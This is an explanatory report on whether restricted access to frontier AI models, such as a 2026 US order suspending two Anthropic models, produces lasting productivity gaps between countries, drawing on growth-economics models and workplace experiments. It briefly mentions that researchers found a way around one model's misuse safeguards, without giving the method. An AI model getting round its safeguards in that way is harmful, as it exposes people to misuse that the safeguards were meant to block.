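# Do differences in access to frontier AI models become lasting productivity gaps between countries?

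## What is the claim, and who has been cut off?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has become an ordinary tool of office work, programming and research, but the strongest AI systems are not available everywhere. A handful of companies, most of them American, build these systems, and the companies and their governments decide who may use them. Laws, company policies or prices leave some countries with weaker systems. A number of officials, researchers and AI executives expect those countries to fall behind in productivity, and some expect them to stay behind.

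A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Customers rarely hold a copy. They send requests over the internet to a data centre where the model runs, and whoever controls the servers can end the service within hours. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, the billions of numbers that make it up, and run it on suitable computers, and nobody can recall the copies. A firm has access to a model if it can use it in practice. This requires a developer willing to sell, a state that permits the use, a price the firm can afford, and enough computing power to serve the request. The access gap between two countries is the difference between the best model usable in one and the best usable in the other.

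Productivity is output per hour worked or, in the broader measure called total factor productivity, output per unit of labour and capital combined. If an hour of work yields $100 of output in country A and $90 in country B, and both grow at 2% a year, the figures after twenty years are about $149 and $134, and B is still 10% behind. This is a level gap, which stays constant in percentage terms because both countries grow at the same rate. If A instead grows at 2.5% a year while B grows at 2%, B is 18% behind after twenty years and 26% behind after forty. This is divergence, a gap that keeps growing in percentage terms. B might also grow faster than A for a while and close the gap. People who say that a country will be "permanently behind" may mean either a level gap or divergence.

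### The cut-off of June 2026

For most wealthy countries, the access gap was a theoretical worry until the summer of 2026. On 9 June Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with heavy safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went only to a small number of partners for defensive work. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered it to suspend all use of both models "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both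 models off for every customer worldwide, including Americans, and left its older models running.

The two sides disagreed about whether the danger justified this. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, spoke of the "operability of a cyber weapon". In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the method exposed only routine abilities. It reported that every other model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration attack, though it had an obvious interest in that finding.

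In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) thought the department had most likely used an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a single company to get an export licence, without public consultation. Officials had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had enforced export controls against access to an AI model. Rozenshtein also doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an "export" under the existing regulations.

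On 26 June the government let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. The same day, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, presented its GPT-5.6 models but, at the government's request, opened them only to a small group of partners it had disclosed to officials. The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet* put the number at 20, citing Bloomberg. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this kind of process the long-term default. The government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

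The episode created only a slight gap between countries. Americans lost Fable 5 along with everyone else, and the interruption lasted nineteen days. Nationality decided who could use an Anthropic model only near the end, when some US organisations had Mythos 5 again and their foreign counterparts were still waiting. It is hard to see how this could have changed any country's productivity. But foreign governments were alarmed to discover that Washington could cut off access overnight. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said it is "never a good idea to have one option" (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*). At the G7 summit in France, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, proposed privileged access to the newest models for "trusted partners". An analyst at the think tank CEPA pointed out that Washington could grant or remove allies' privileges at will.

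### Other forms of the gap

Chinese companies have been excluded for far longer, and by the sellers themselves. *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere* reports that OpenAI closed its programming interface to users in China in 2024. Microsoft then directed customers there to an equivalent service from its Chinese partner, 21Vianet. Anthropic does not serve companies in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended the ban to firms controlled by owners in such places, for instance through a stake of more than 50%, wherever those firms operate. A Chinese-owned factory in Germany therefore cannot buy Anthropic's services, though a German-owned one can. One of Anthropic's reasons was distillation, the training of one model on the outputs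 of a stronger one, which lets a competitor reproduce part of a capability without paying to develop it.

Developers also release models in stages, starting with a small group. The original Mythos went to 12 partners, mainly US technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 organisations that Anthropic did not name, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). In *Cut Off*, written a month before the June order, Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, expected this to become the normal sequence. A new model would go first to US security agencies, then to trusted defenders (most of them American), then to vetted firms. Everyone else would get it a few months after its development, often only inside a limited product such as a chatbot, and by then the next model would already be going through the same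 stages. Countries that get access last would always be late, but by roughly the same number of months each time.

Some governments block foreign models themselves. Voidly (2026), which tests whether websites can be reached from inside various countries, found that every attempt to reach ChatGPT from China failed, while every attempt to reach Claude's website succeeded, even though Anthropic refuses Chinese customers. In Russia, it found interference with all five Western AI addresses it tried, but at rates between 3.8% and 8.1%, which suggests patchy disruption rather than a complete block. Google's Gemini showed signs of blocking or interference in 17 countries.

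Price shuts out people who are allowed to use frontier models. OpenAI charged $30 per million output tokens (words or pieces of words) for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in its family, and $6 for Luna, the cheapest. At $20 a month, a ChatGPT Plus subscription costs 0.3% of an annual income of $80,000 and 24% of an income of $1,000. Leicht adds that any given capability quickly gets cheaper, while the best capability available at any time has been getting more expensive. If both trends continue, poor users will be able to afford today's best models in a year or two, but never the best models available at the time.

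Access also depends on computing power, because each request to a model uses scarce chips and developers who run short ration their customers. High-income countries host 77% of the world's capacity in co-location data centres, which rent out space for computers, and low-income countries host less than 0.1%, according to World Bank figures in The Express Tribune (2026). A firm can rent computers across a border, but the United States has begun to regulate that too. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule in force since 19 November. The rule extends a licence requirement for advanced chips to data centres that provide significant computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also covers shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except those to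 American-owned buyers.

These chip rules also affect countries that are not on the list. Together with tighter defences against distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic, they are delaying new Chinese models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Chinese open-weight models are the obvious fallback for a country that loses American ones, so a delay in China also sets back everyone who would depend on them.

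### The claim and the people who make it

The strongest form of the claim is that frontier models are becoming a general input to production, as electricity did. On this view, a country with the best models writes software, designs products and makes discoveries sooner than one without them. It earns more as a result, learns from using the models, and invests the proceeds, partly in even better AI. Its advantage grows each year until other countries can no longer catch up, even if their access is restored.

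Leicht explained the mechanism most fully in an interview that Reed (2026) recorded a week after the June order. A country with a few months' lead finds the better material or design first. It builds and tests it, feeds the results back into the AI system and begins the next round while its rivals are still on the first. It might also register the patents before them. "You're always a few months earlier", Leicht said, and if the world moves fast enough the advantage compounds. In the same answer he gave the main reason to doubt this. If a new product takes 24 months to come off a production line, a few months' head start on the design matters little, and he called that a realistic picture of the near term. So on his account the outcome depends heavily on how fast factories, trials and customers can respond, and better models alone do not determine that speed.

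The best-known name for this fear comes from *The Next Great Divergence*, a report published in December 2025 by the Asia-Pacific office of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026), an article on the report's findings, draws a parallel with the nineteenth century. In 1800 there was almost no income gap between the world's regions, but by 1900 the countries that had adopted steam power and mechanised production were far richer than the rest. Many poorer countries have been catching up for much of the past fifty years, and UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) warned that AI could erode those gains. In a presentation also called *The Next Great Divergence*, UNDP's chief economist for the region, Schellekens (2025), judged that the forces pulling countries apart are "likely to dominate" over those that help poor ones leapfrog.

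UNDP's reasons, however, mainly concern electricity, broadband and skills rather than who may buy a frontier model. Roughly a quarter of the Asia-Pacific population is offline, and fewer than one in five rural residents can do a basic spreadsheet calculation. A country in that position would gain little from access to Fable 5 on the day of its release. UNDP also says that divergence is not inevitable. Its work is therefore evidence that unequal readiness could cause divergence, but only weak evidence that an export order or a staged release would.

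OpenAI, which sells the product that countries are supposed to be missing, has issued a similar warning. In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, Osborne (2026) wrote that a small number of countries could pull further ahead while others fall behind in ways that "will be difficult to reverse". George Osborne, a former British finance minister, runs OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme of partnerships with governments, which the article promotes. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) calls access "the admission ticket" and claims that the gains from advanced use compound across an economy. The data behind this claim compare how intensively people in different countries use the same subscription, so they don't show whether the gains compound.

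Some researchers doubt that countries without frontier developers will fall behind. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers (countries of some weight that do not lead in AI) can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their economies and governments. Researchers at Forethought argue that AI needs other inputs to produce anything and that most of those inputs are outside the United States, so much of the economic gain should arise there too. Both arguments assume that middle powers can get the models. Leicht and Ball wrote theirs in February 2026, four months before the June order.

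### Carnegie's four scenarios

The risk to a restricted country depends on the state of the technology. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, Carnegie, October 2026) sorts the possibilities by the speed of progress at the frontier and by the "frontier premium", the advantage of the best systems over open or cheap alternatives. Each can be high or low, which makes four worlds: "Adopt for Advantage", "Transform or Die", "Tiered Access" and "Chokepoint World".

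In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. One company or a few develop systems that others cannot easily copy, because the gains come from enormous computing power and the developers have learned to prevent distillation and protect their methods. The United States keeps its lead in chips, and the gap between American and Chinese systems widens quickly. Washington then has the power to limit who may use the best models and a reason to do so, and allies bargain for a place in a tiered system. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy see the beginnings of such a regime in the events of June. They advise middle powers in this world to control something that the AI supply chain cannot do without.

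The forecast of permanent divergence more or less assumes Chokepoint World. Where the premium is small, a country barred from the best model loses little by using the next one, and its success depends on how well it uses what it has. Where the premium is large but progress is slow, the country loses more, but others have time to work out how to match the best model. The size of the premium and the pace of progress also affect each other, as the Carnegie researchers concede. Heavy spending on computing power may produce both fast progress and a large premium, and the world may move from one quadrant to another.

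### What would have to be true

The claim joins four propositions, and each of them can fail separately.

The claim first requires that better models raise productivity. The relevant comparison is between the best model and the second best, because hardly any restricted country would have to go without AI altogether. A country could gain a lot from using AI but only a little more from using the newest version. If that extra gain is small, even a long exclusion would reduce productivity only slightly.

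The claim also requires that substitutes stay worse than frontier models. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that China was about six months behind the United States, and Leicht estimates that the fast followers are six to nine months behind. With a lag that short, an open or foreign model soon matches any model a country has lost access to, and the harm depends on how much newer frontier models can do that the substitute cannot.

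For the claim to hold, access must also be what limits use. Lifting a government's or developer's restriction will not make firms more productive if they hardly use the models they are already free to buy. Their problem is an adoption lag, the number of years by which one country's productive use of a technology trails another's. An adoption lag can make a country poorer for decades, but it needs a different explanation and remedy than restricted access does.

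Finally, the difference must accumulate. A country that receives every model nine months late, but is otherwise like the leader, makes the same improvements nine months later. The two diverge only if something makes the leader grow faster year after year, such as Leicht's cycle of designing, testing and redesigning, or profits that pay for the next, better model.

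## When does being behind turn into falling further behind?

Growth economists studied this question long before anyone restricted an AI model. They usually describe a leader whose productivity rises at a steady rate and a follower that adopts the leader's techniques late or incompletely. They call the leader's productivity "the frontier", but "the leader" avoids confusion with frontier AI models. Most of their economic models take the leader's growth rate as given, which keeps the basic arithmetic simple but leaves out the possibility that AI does research and speeds up its own improvement.

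### A constant delay

Suppose a country repeats everything the leader does, D years later. If the leader's productivity grows at the rate g, the follower's productivity as a share of the leader's is

exp(−g × D)

where exp(x) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The follower stands today where the leader stood D years ago, and the leader has since grown by a factor of exp(g × D). The calendar date does not appear in the formula, so the share is the same after five years as after fifty. The follower is permanently behind, but it has a level gap and not divergence. How large the gap is depends heavily on how fast the leader grows:

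| Leader's growth per year | Follower 9 months late | Follower 1 year late | Follower 10 years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5% behind | 2% behind | 18% behind |
| 5% | 4% behind | 5% behind | 39% behind |
| 18% | 13% behind | 16% behind | 83% behind |

Rich countries have long grown at something like 2%. The 18% row belongs to a hypothetical economy in which machines do all the work.

The constant delay is the simpler of two models that Nelson and Phelps (1966) proposed in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*. Their example was American farmers, among whom the better educated adopted new methods earlier because they could make better use of information from farm journals, radio and seed companies. In the model, more education shortens the delay but does not change the long-run growth rate, which equals the leader's. Each year taken off the delay raises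 output more when technology advances faster. A country that cuts its delay by a year gains 2% in output at 2% growth and about 20% at 18% growth.

Applied directly to AI access, the formula would overstate the gap, because it delays a country's entire productivity and AI accounts for only part of growth. If frontier models added half a percentage point a year to the leader's growth, a country that got each model nine months late would be about 0.4% poorer than if it had got them without delay. A capability lag is also separate from an adoption lag. If firms in a country take ten years to reorganise around a new technology, and a restriction then delays each model by nine months, the country trails by ten years and nine months, but the restriction causes only the nine months.

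### When growth speeds up

If the follower stays D years behind the leader, the gap between them equals the leader's growth over the last D years, so it widens only while the leader is growing faster than it did D years earlier. For example, if the follower is one year behind and the leader's annual growth jumps from 2% to 10%, the gap widens from 2% to 9.5% over the next year. Then the follower speeds up too, and the gap stays at 9.5% for as long as the leader keeps growing at 10%. If the leader's growth drops back to 2%, the follower has one more year of 10% growth and the gap shrinks back to 2%.

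Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, applied this reasoning to poor countries in a world where AI causes a boom. An accompanying essay, Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), compares the effect to cyclists thirty seconds apart who reach a descent. The leader speeds up first and the distance between them opens, although they are still thirty seconds apart. (Coefficient Giving is a philanthropic funder, and Latham-Proença makes grants there.)

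In the central scenario, growth in the leading economies rises from 2% to 18% over fifteen years, and poor countries get the same boost ten years late. Latham-Proença compares a poor country that gets the delayed boost with the same country getting it at once. The proportional income gap between the two widens for twenty-five years, until the delayed country has received the full boost. By then its income is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. The ratio then stays constant, because nothing in the model would close or widen the gap.

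The 18% comes from a simulation of full automation by the economists Korinek and Suh, and Latham-Proença stresses that it is a benchmark, not a forecast. If machines take over only three quarters of the tasks that people still do, growth peaks at 12.1%, and the ten-year delay leaves the country with a little over a third of the income it could have had. If they take over half, growth peaks at 7.7% and the country has a bit more than half of that income. In a survey that Coefficient Giving cites, AI experts who were asked to assume rapid progress expected much lower annual growth, roughly 5% in 2050.

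A ten-year delay is also far longer than any access restriction so far. Latham-Proença attributes that delay to expensive machines, low wages, unreliable power and a shortage of engineers. Leicht estimated a delay of six to nine months for the fast followers in AI. With a nine-month delay, even the boom to 18% growth would leave a country only about 11% poorer than with prompt access. That is a great deal of money for a rich country, but the gap would stop widening nine months after the leader reached its top growth rate.

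The gap also depends on what happens after the boom. Coefficient Giving sketches four possibilities. If growth stays high everywhere, the gap stops changing. If the boom fades, the follower keeps growing fast for a while after the leader has slowed, and the part of the gap that the boom created disappears. If growth stays high but poor countries grow faster than rich ones, as standard theory predicts for places short of capital, the gap closes. The gap keeps widening only if growth accelerates without limit. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* likewise puts accelerating growth first among its arguments that the leading country in AI might leave all others behind.

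This assumes that the delay stays constant, and Latham-Proença gives a reason why it might. Firms automate a task once a machine is cheaper than a worker, and machine costs keep falling. Suppose those costs halve every three years, and machines in one country are ten times more expensive, relative to labour, than in the leading country. The first country then needs a little over three more halvings before each task is worth automating, so it automates each one about ten years later. A restriction that doubled the price of AI for a country would delay it by one halving period, which is three years in this example but would be six months if costs halved every six months. So when progress is faster, a country loses more from each year of delay, but the delays that come from price are shorter.

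The delay could also lengthen. Coefficient Giving expects an AI boom to pull capital out of poor countries, which would raise their interest rates and make machines harder to afford. A lengthening delay widens the income gap even if growth doesn't accelerate, but it does so slowly at ordinary growth rates. If a follower's delay lengthens by a month every year, its economy grows at eleven twelfths of the leader's rate, or 1.83% a year against 2%. After sixty years it is five years further behind, which lowers its income relative to the leader's by about another 10%.

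### Learning from the leader

Nelson and Phelps were not satisfied with the constant delay. It is unreasonable, they wrote, to suppose that the delay has nothing to do with how profitable the unused techniques are. A country far behind the leader has a large stock of proven methods to copy, and copying them should let it grow quickly. In their other model, the follower closes a fixed share c of the gap every year:

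yearly gain in the follower's productivity = c × (leader's productivity − follower's productivity)

If a follower closes c = 10% of its gap with the leader each year, it grows 10% a year when it is at half the leader's level. Its growth slows as it gets closer because there is less left to copy, falling to 2% at 83% of the leader's level. If the leader is also growing at 2%, the follower stays at 83%. In general, the follower settles at c/(c + g) of the leader's level, where g is the leader's growth rate.

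If the leader instead grows at 12%, roughly the case in which machines take over three quarters of human tasks, the follower settles at 10/22, or 45%, of the leader's level. That puts it 55% behind, compared with 17% before, and half of the adjustment happens in a little over three years. But the follower ends up growing at 12% too. Whatever the leader's growth rate, the gap eventually stops widening, because a wider gap gives the follower more to copy and speeds up its growth. The follower's lag in years even shrinks, from about nine at 2% growth to under seven at 12%.

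*Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) applies nearly the same equation to AI. It considers a country that has no AI industry of its own and rents foreign models, for example through a web interface. The country's catch-up rate equals a general speed of diffusion multiplied by a factor for its openness to trade, its foreign investment or its ability to absorb technology. The model is a sketch without estimates, but in it an export order would lower openness and therefore the catch-up rate.

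A restriction could instead leave c unchanged and lower the level that the follower can reach. A country that must use models six months behind the best is copying the leader as it was six months ago. In the example with 2% growth, this six-month lag lowers the follower from 83% of the leader's level to about 82.5%, while halving c from 10% to 5% lowers it to 71%. With 12% growth, the lag lowers the follower from 45% to 43%, and halving c lowers it to 29%. So a restriction does much more damage if it slows the general spread of technology, for example because engineers stop working with foreign partners or investors stay away. A ban on the newest model, with last year's still on sale, is closer to the six-month lag, which does less damage.

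If total exclusion reduces c to zero and the country makes no improvements of its own, it falls further behind the leader for as long as the exclusion lasts. Hardly any country is in that position with AI.

### When learning has a speed limit

The equation of Nelson and Phelps has an odd consequence for very poor countries. With c = 10%, a country at a tenth of the leader's level should be growing at 90% a year, and no country has ever done anything of the kind. In a rival version, which economists call logistic, growth from copying is

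c × (1 − follower's productivity ÷ leader's productivity)

and can never exceed c, however far behind the country falls. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, a draft of their 2005 handbook chapter, explain the difference by the difficulty of adopting distant technologies. A country without reliable electricity cannot do much with a modern chip plant, and being further behind does not help.

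The two versions look alike and behave alike as long as the leader is slow. With c = 10% and g = 2%, the logistic follower settles at 1 − 2/10, or 80% of the leader's level, against 83% before. With the leader at 12% they part ways. The logistic follower can grow at no more than 10%, so it never matches the leader and its relative position sinks towards zero. Starting from the two settled positions, a jump in the leader's growth from 2% to 12% would lead to the following shares of the leader's productivity:

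| Years after the jump | Nelson–Phelps follower | Logistic follower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 80% |
| 10 | 50% | 38% |
| 20 | 46% | 23% |
| 50 | 45% | 8% |

The right-hand column shows divergence in the full sense, with the follower falling further behind even as it gets richer. By the end, its productivity is growing at about 9% a year, several times faster than rich countries usually grow, and doubling in a little under eight years.

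If a logistic follower's own innovation also adds a rate h to its growth, it can keep pace with the leader as long as c + h is greater than g. With c = 10% and h = 3%, it can match a leader's 12% growth, though only at 10% of the leader's level. Without its own innovation, its level would fall towards zero relative to the leader's.

By the same condition, a restriction on access turns a stable gap into a widening one only if the leader's growth rate lies between the country's catch-up rates with and without the restriction. Suppose a restriction cut a country's catch-up rate, c, from 10% to 5%. If the leader grew at 2%, the country would fall from 80% of the leader's level to 60% and stay there. If the leader grew at 6%, the country would settle at 40% with full access but would keep falling further behind under the restriction.

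Benhabib and Spiegel tested which version better fits the productivity records of 84 countries from 1960 to 1995. They estimated a general formula with an exponent that equals −1 in the Nelson–Phelps case and 1 in the logistic case. Their main estimate was 2.3, which is compatible with 1 and, by a fairly lenient statistical standard, greater than zero, so it favours the logistic version. The result is not very firm, because when they measured schooling over the whole period instead of at its start, the estimate moved close to 1 but they could no longer rule out zero.

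In their model, c and h rise with education, so a country below some minimum level of schooling cannot keep up. They put that minimum at an average of 1.78 years for adults over 25 in 1960. Of the 27 countries below it, 22 fell further behind the United States over the next 35 years. By 1995 the minimum had risen to 1.95 years, and only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it. So some countries have fallen further behind for decades, but they were countries where adults had very little schooling. These estimates also come from a period of ordinary American growth. If the leading country grew several times faster, the minimum would rise, and countries now safely above it might fall below it.

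### Countries that cannot afford to catch up

The ratio between average incomes in the world's richest and poorest regions rose from 3 in 1820 to 19 in 1998. Yet over roughly the last fifty years of that period, most rich and middle-income countries were settling into similar growth rates. *The Effect of Financial Development on Convergence* (Aghion, Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes, 2005) reports these figures and tries to explain both facts. Economists call this pattern convergence clubs. Countries within a club grow at the same rate in the long run, while the income gaps between clubs widen.

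One explanation is that firms in countries that are behind can't borrow enough to adopt foreign technology. A firm has to spend money to master a foreign technique and adapt it to local conditions, and the cost rises as the technology gets more advanced. The firm must borrow, but where courts protect creditors badly, lenders fear fraud and will lend only a small multiple of what the firm earns. Those earnings depend on the country's own productivity. So the further a country falls behind, the less its firms can invest relative to what they need, which counteracts the advantage of having more technology to copy.

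In the model, countries fall into three groups. Those with good credit markets grow at the leader's rate, and more credit would not bring them any closer to the leader. Those with middling credit markets also grow at the leader's rate, but from a lower level. Those whose credit markets are below a certain threshold grow more slowly than the leader forever. This threshold rises with the leader's growth rate, because the minimum a firm must be able to invest, relative to wages, rises in proportion to that rate. If the leader's growth rate rose sixfold, so would this minimum, and some countries that now keep up would fall into the third group.

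Aghion and colleagues estimated the threshold from data on 71 countries between 1960 and 1995. A country could keep up if private credit exceeded about 25% of its GDP, as it did in 37 of the 71. Thirty countries were very likely to converge to the leader's growth rate, 7 were very likely to diverge, and the other 34 were uncertain. In Canada, whose prime minister was among those alarmed by the June order, private credit was about 61% of GDP. Losing access to a model seems unlikely to push such a country into the diverging group. It would lower the level of technology that Canadian firms could jump to, and perhaps raise the cost of each jump, so Canada's productivity would end up somewhat lower but still grow at the leader's rate.

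On average, the countries in the study closed almost 5% of the distance to their long-run position each year. A realistic c is therefore roughly 3% in the Nelson–Phelps version and 7% in the logistic one, both below the 10% used in the examples above. If the logistic version is right, the average follower would begin to diverge from the leader once the leader grew faster than about 7% a year, even with full access to the leader's technology.

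In one variant of this theory, by Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes, countries must build institutions for modern research before they can join the upper clubs, and they may have only a limited period to do it. If AI opened a similar period, a few years without access could matter long after the restriction ended. But the model describes countries without research institutions, and Canada, Germany and Japan built theirs long ago.

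### Imitation and unsuitable technology

In Krugman's *A Model of Innovation, Technology Transfer, and the World Distribution of Income* (1979), the gap between countries lies in which goods they can make. The "North" invents new products, so the number of products grows at rate g. Each year the "South" learns to make a share m of the goods that only the North can produce. In the long run, the North has a monopoly on g/(g + m) of all goods. With m = 10%, that is 17% of goods if the number of products grows at 2% a year and 55% if it grows at 12%. The remaining share, m/(g + m), is the same expression that Nelson and Phelps found for the follower's position.

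The North's wages relative to the South's rise with its share of exclusive goods. Faster invention therefore helps the North and faster imitation helps the South, so the North has a selfish reason to restrict the South's access to technology. Restricting access to AI would lower the rate of imitation, m. Halving m to 5% would raise the North's share of exclusive goods from 17% to 29% at the slower rate of invention, and relative wages in the South would fall once and then stabilise. The North has to keep inventing to hold its position, because its share of exclusive goods would otherwise shrink to zero.

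Trade also reduces the harm of being behind in this model, since the South can buy new goods before it learns to make them. A country without the best AI model can still import drugs or software designed elsewhere with it. It loses the profits and well-paid work but keeps much of the benefit to consumers.

*Appropriate Technology and Growth* (Basu and Weil, 1998) drops the assumption made so far that better technology is equally useful everywhere. In its model, each technique suits a particular combination of inputs, such as a certain amount of machinery per worker, so an improvement in a highly automated factory does nothing for a workshop with hand tools. Technology then spreads slowly even if everyone knows about it at once and adopting it costs nothing. A poor country has to accumulate capital before the rich country's methods become useful to it, but if it follows the same policies,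 it eventually reaches the same income. A ban on the newest technology may do such a country no harm for years, because it could not yet have used it.

Acemoglu and Zilibotti made the same point about skills in *Productivity Differences* (2001). Companies in rich countries do most of the world's research, and they design machines for their own workers, many of whom are highly educated. Poor countries can get the same machines but must often run them with less-skilled workers. In the 1960s, the American engine maker Cummins set up production of the same truck engine with partners in Japan and India. The Japanese plant soon matched American quality and cost. In the Indian plant, where workers lacked the technical training to convert the designs, costs were 3.5 to 4.1 times the American level.

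A calculation with their output formula shows how a gap can widen even when access is equal. Suppose two countries have 100 workers each, of whom 50 are skilled in the rich country and 10 in the poor one. If the machines for skilled and unskilled workers are equally good, the poor country produces 80% as much as the rich one. If the machines for skilled workers then become four times as good in both countries, output rises by 125% in the rich country and by 56% in the poor one, so the poor country now produces 56% as much as the rich one. The gap stops widening once the two kinds of machine improve at the same pace.

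Acemoglu and Zilibotti then asked how much of the real gap such a mismatch could explain. Average output per worker in developing countries was 21% of the American level. A standard model, which counts only differences in capital and schooling, predicts 41%, while their model, which adds the mismatch, predicts 28%. Their estimate comes from a calibration, not a direct test, but the pattern across industries fits it. Developing countries trailed the United States most in the industries that use the least skilled labour. If they simply lacked high technology, we would expect them to trail least in those industries.

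If frontier AI works best with skilled workers, losing access to it would hurt countries with many skilled workers the most. Germany or South Korea would lose a tool their workforces could have used straight away, while Mali would lose very little. Poor countries would gain more from technology designed for their own conditions. Acemoglu and Zilibotti calculated that differences in output per worker would be much smaller if researchers did not design technology for the needs of rich economies. Some of this adaptation doesn't require the best model, because an open-weight model that is good enough for the work can be retrained on local languages, crop data or medical records.

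## How much more productive is a worker or firm with a better model?

How much a delay of some months hurts a country's productivity depends on how much more its workers get done with the newest model than with the one before it. Few studies isolate that extra gain, and most measure the value of having AI at all. Economists usually give one group of workers an AI tool and another group none, and they mostly find gains of 15% to 50%, according to a review that Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) cite in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. Real cut-offs like Italy's short ban on ChatGPT in 2023 have the same limitation, because the ban took away the whole service and not just its latest version.

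### Thirteen models, one set of tasks

A Yale experiment came closest to answering this question. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to one of thirteen models of different ages and sizes, or to no AI. Most came from an online research platform, and Merali rejected about nine in ten applicants. The tasks took 26 minutes on average. In one, a manager corrected a junior analyst's report on whether a textile company should expand into Greece, checking the figures against two International Monetary Fund documents. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if an experienced professional graded it at least 5 out of 7.

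Having any AI seemed to help a lot. Base earnings per minute rose by 81%, from $0.69 to $1.24, and the average grade rose from 3.3 to 3.9. But the 81% may overstate the gain, because a few people who finish very quickly can pull up average earnings per minute. The average time per task fell by only about two minutes, which could be chance.

Newer models brought a smaller gain. Participants took about 8% less time for each year newer their model was. The reduction was 10.7% on analytical tasks, such as interpreting test results or writing a report. On "agentic" tasks, which involve several steps in other software (drawing up a project timeline in a spreadsheet and emailing it, for example), it was 4.8%, too small to distinguish from zero. The difference between the two kinds of task is uncertain, because the agentic reduction rose to nearly 10% when Merali adjusted for participants' backgrounds,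 though its margin of error still included zero.

The gain from a better model could also be a good deal smaller than 8%, because that estimate includes the gain from having any AI at all. Merali dated each model in months from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and put the participants without AI at month zero. If people with AI are faster than people without it, the trend line slopes downwards even if all thirteen models are equally useful.

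Merali's other test compares only the 316 participants who used a model, according to how much computing power went into training it. Ten times as much computing power was associated with about 6% less time per task, but a difference at least that large would appear by chance about three times in ten if computing power had no effect (p ≈ 0.31). For the analytical tasks alone, after adjusting for background, the estimate was about 1%. Merali combines the 6% and the 8% to attribute 56% of each year's progress to computing power and 44% to better algorithms, but this split can't be more reliable than those two estimates.

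Better models did bring a clear benefit in an earlier experiment. In Merali's first *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), 300 professional translators worked with thirteen models or with none. Each tenfold increase in training computing power cut their time by 12.3% and improved their grades. Translators who had been slow without AI saved 21.1%, and fast ones 4.9%. Merali calculated that a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power of the largest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would have given 73% of its gain, and one with about a hundredth would have given 55%. But translation suits language models unusually well, and all of these models are long out of date.

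In the 2025 experiment, participants working with a model produced answers of about the same quality whichever model they had, averaging about 4.3 on the seven-point scale, compared with 3.5 for unaided participants. Merali also had graders mark answers that models had written without human help. These improved by about half a point for every tenfold increase in computing power, and the best models averaged more than 6. People improved the drafts of weak models, which scored 3.3 to 3.7 on their own, but made the drafts of strong models worse. With the strongest models, many participants would have earned the bonus by submitting the answer unchanged.

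Merali concludes that people can improve a draft only if it is not much better than what they would have written themselves. Gains also depend on how people use the model. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), participants taught themselves a technical subject with or without a language model. Skill at getting useful answers from the model, filtering them and checking them predicted who gained from it, while earlier grades and prior knowledge did not. People who lacked this skill gained little or even did worse. Results became more equal when participants received diagrams of the subject's main concepts, with no change of model.

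For someone who works alongside a chatbot, a better model seems to save some time but add little quality. The evidence comes from tasks of 20 to 60 minutes and models that could only exchange text. Merali's participants had no tools that let the model open files, run programs and correct its own mistakes, and most recent progress has been in these abilities.

### From faster code to finished software

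Software developers have had such AI tools longest. Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main platform for storing and sharing code, through three generations of tools. The first, from 2022, was autocomplete, which suggests the next lines as the developer types. Agents that edit whole projects while the developer watches arrived in early 2025, and agents that work alone and return a finished change for review followed a few months later. The researchers compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, because a present-day developer who appears not to use AI may be using it privately.

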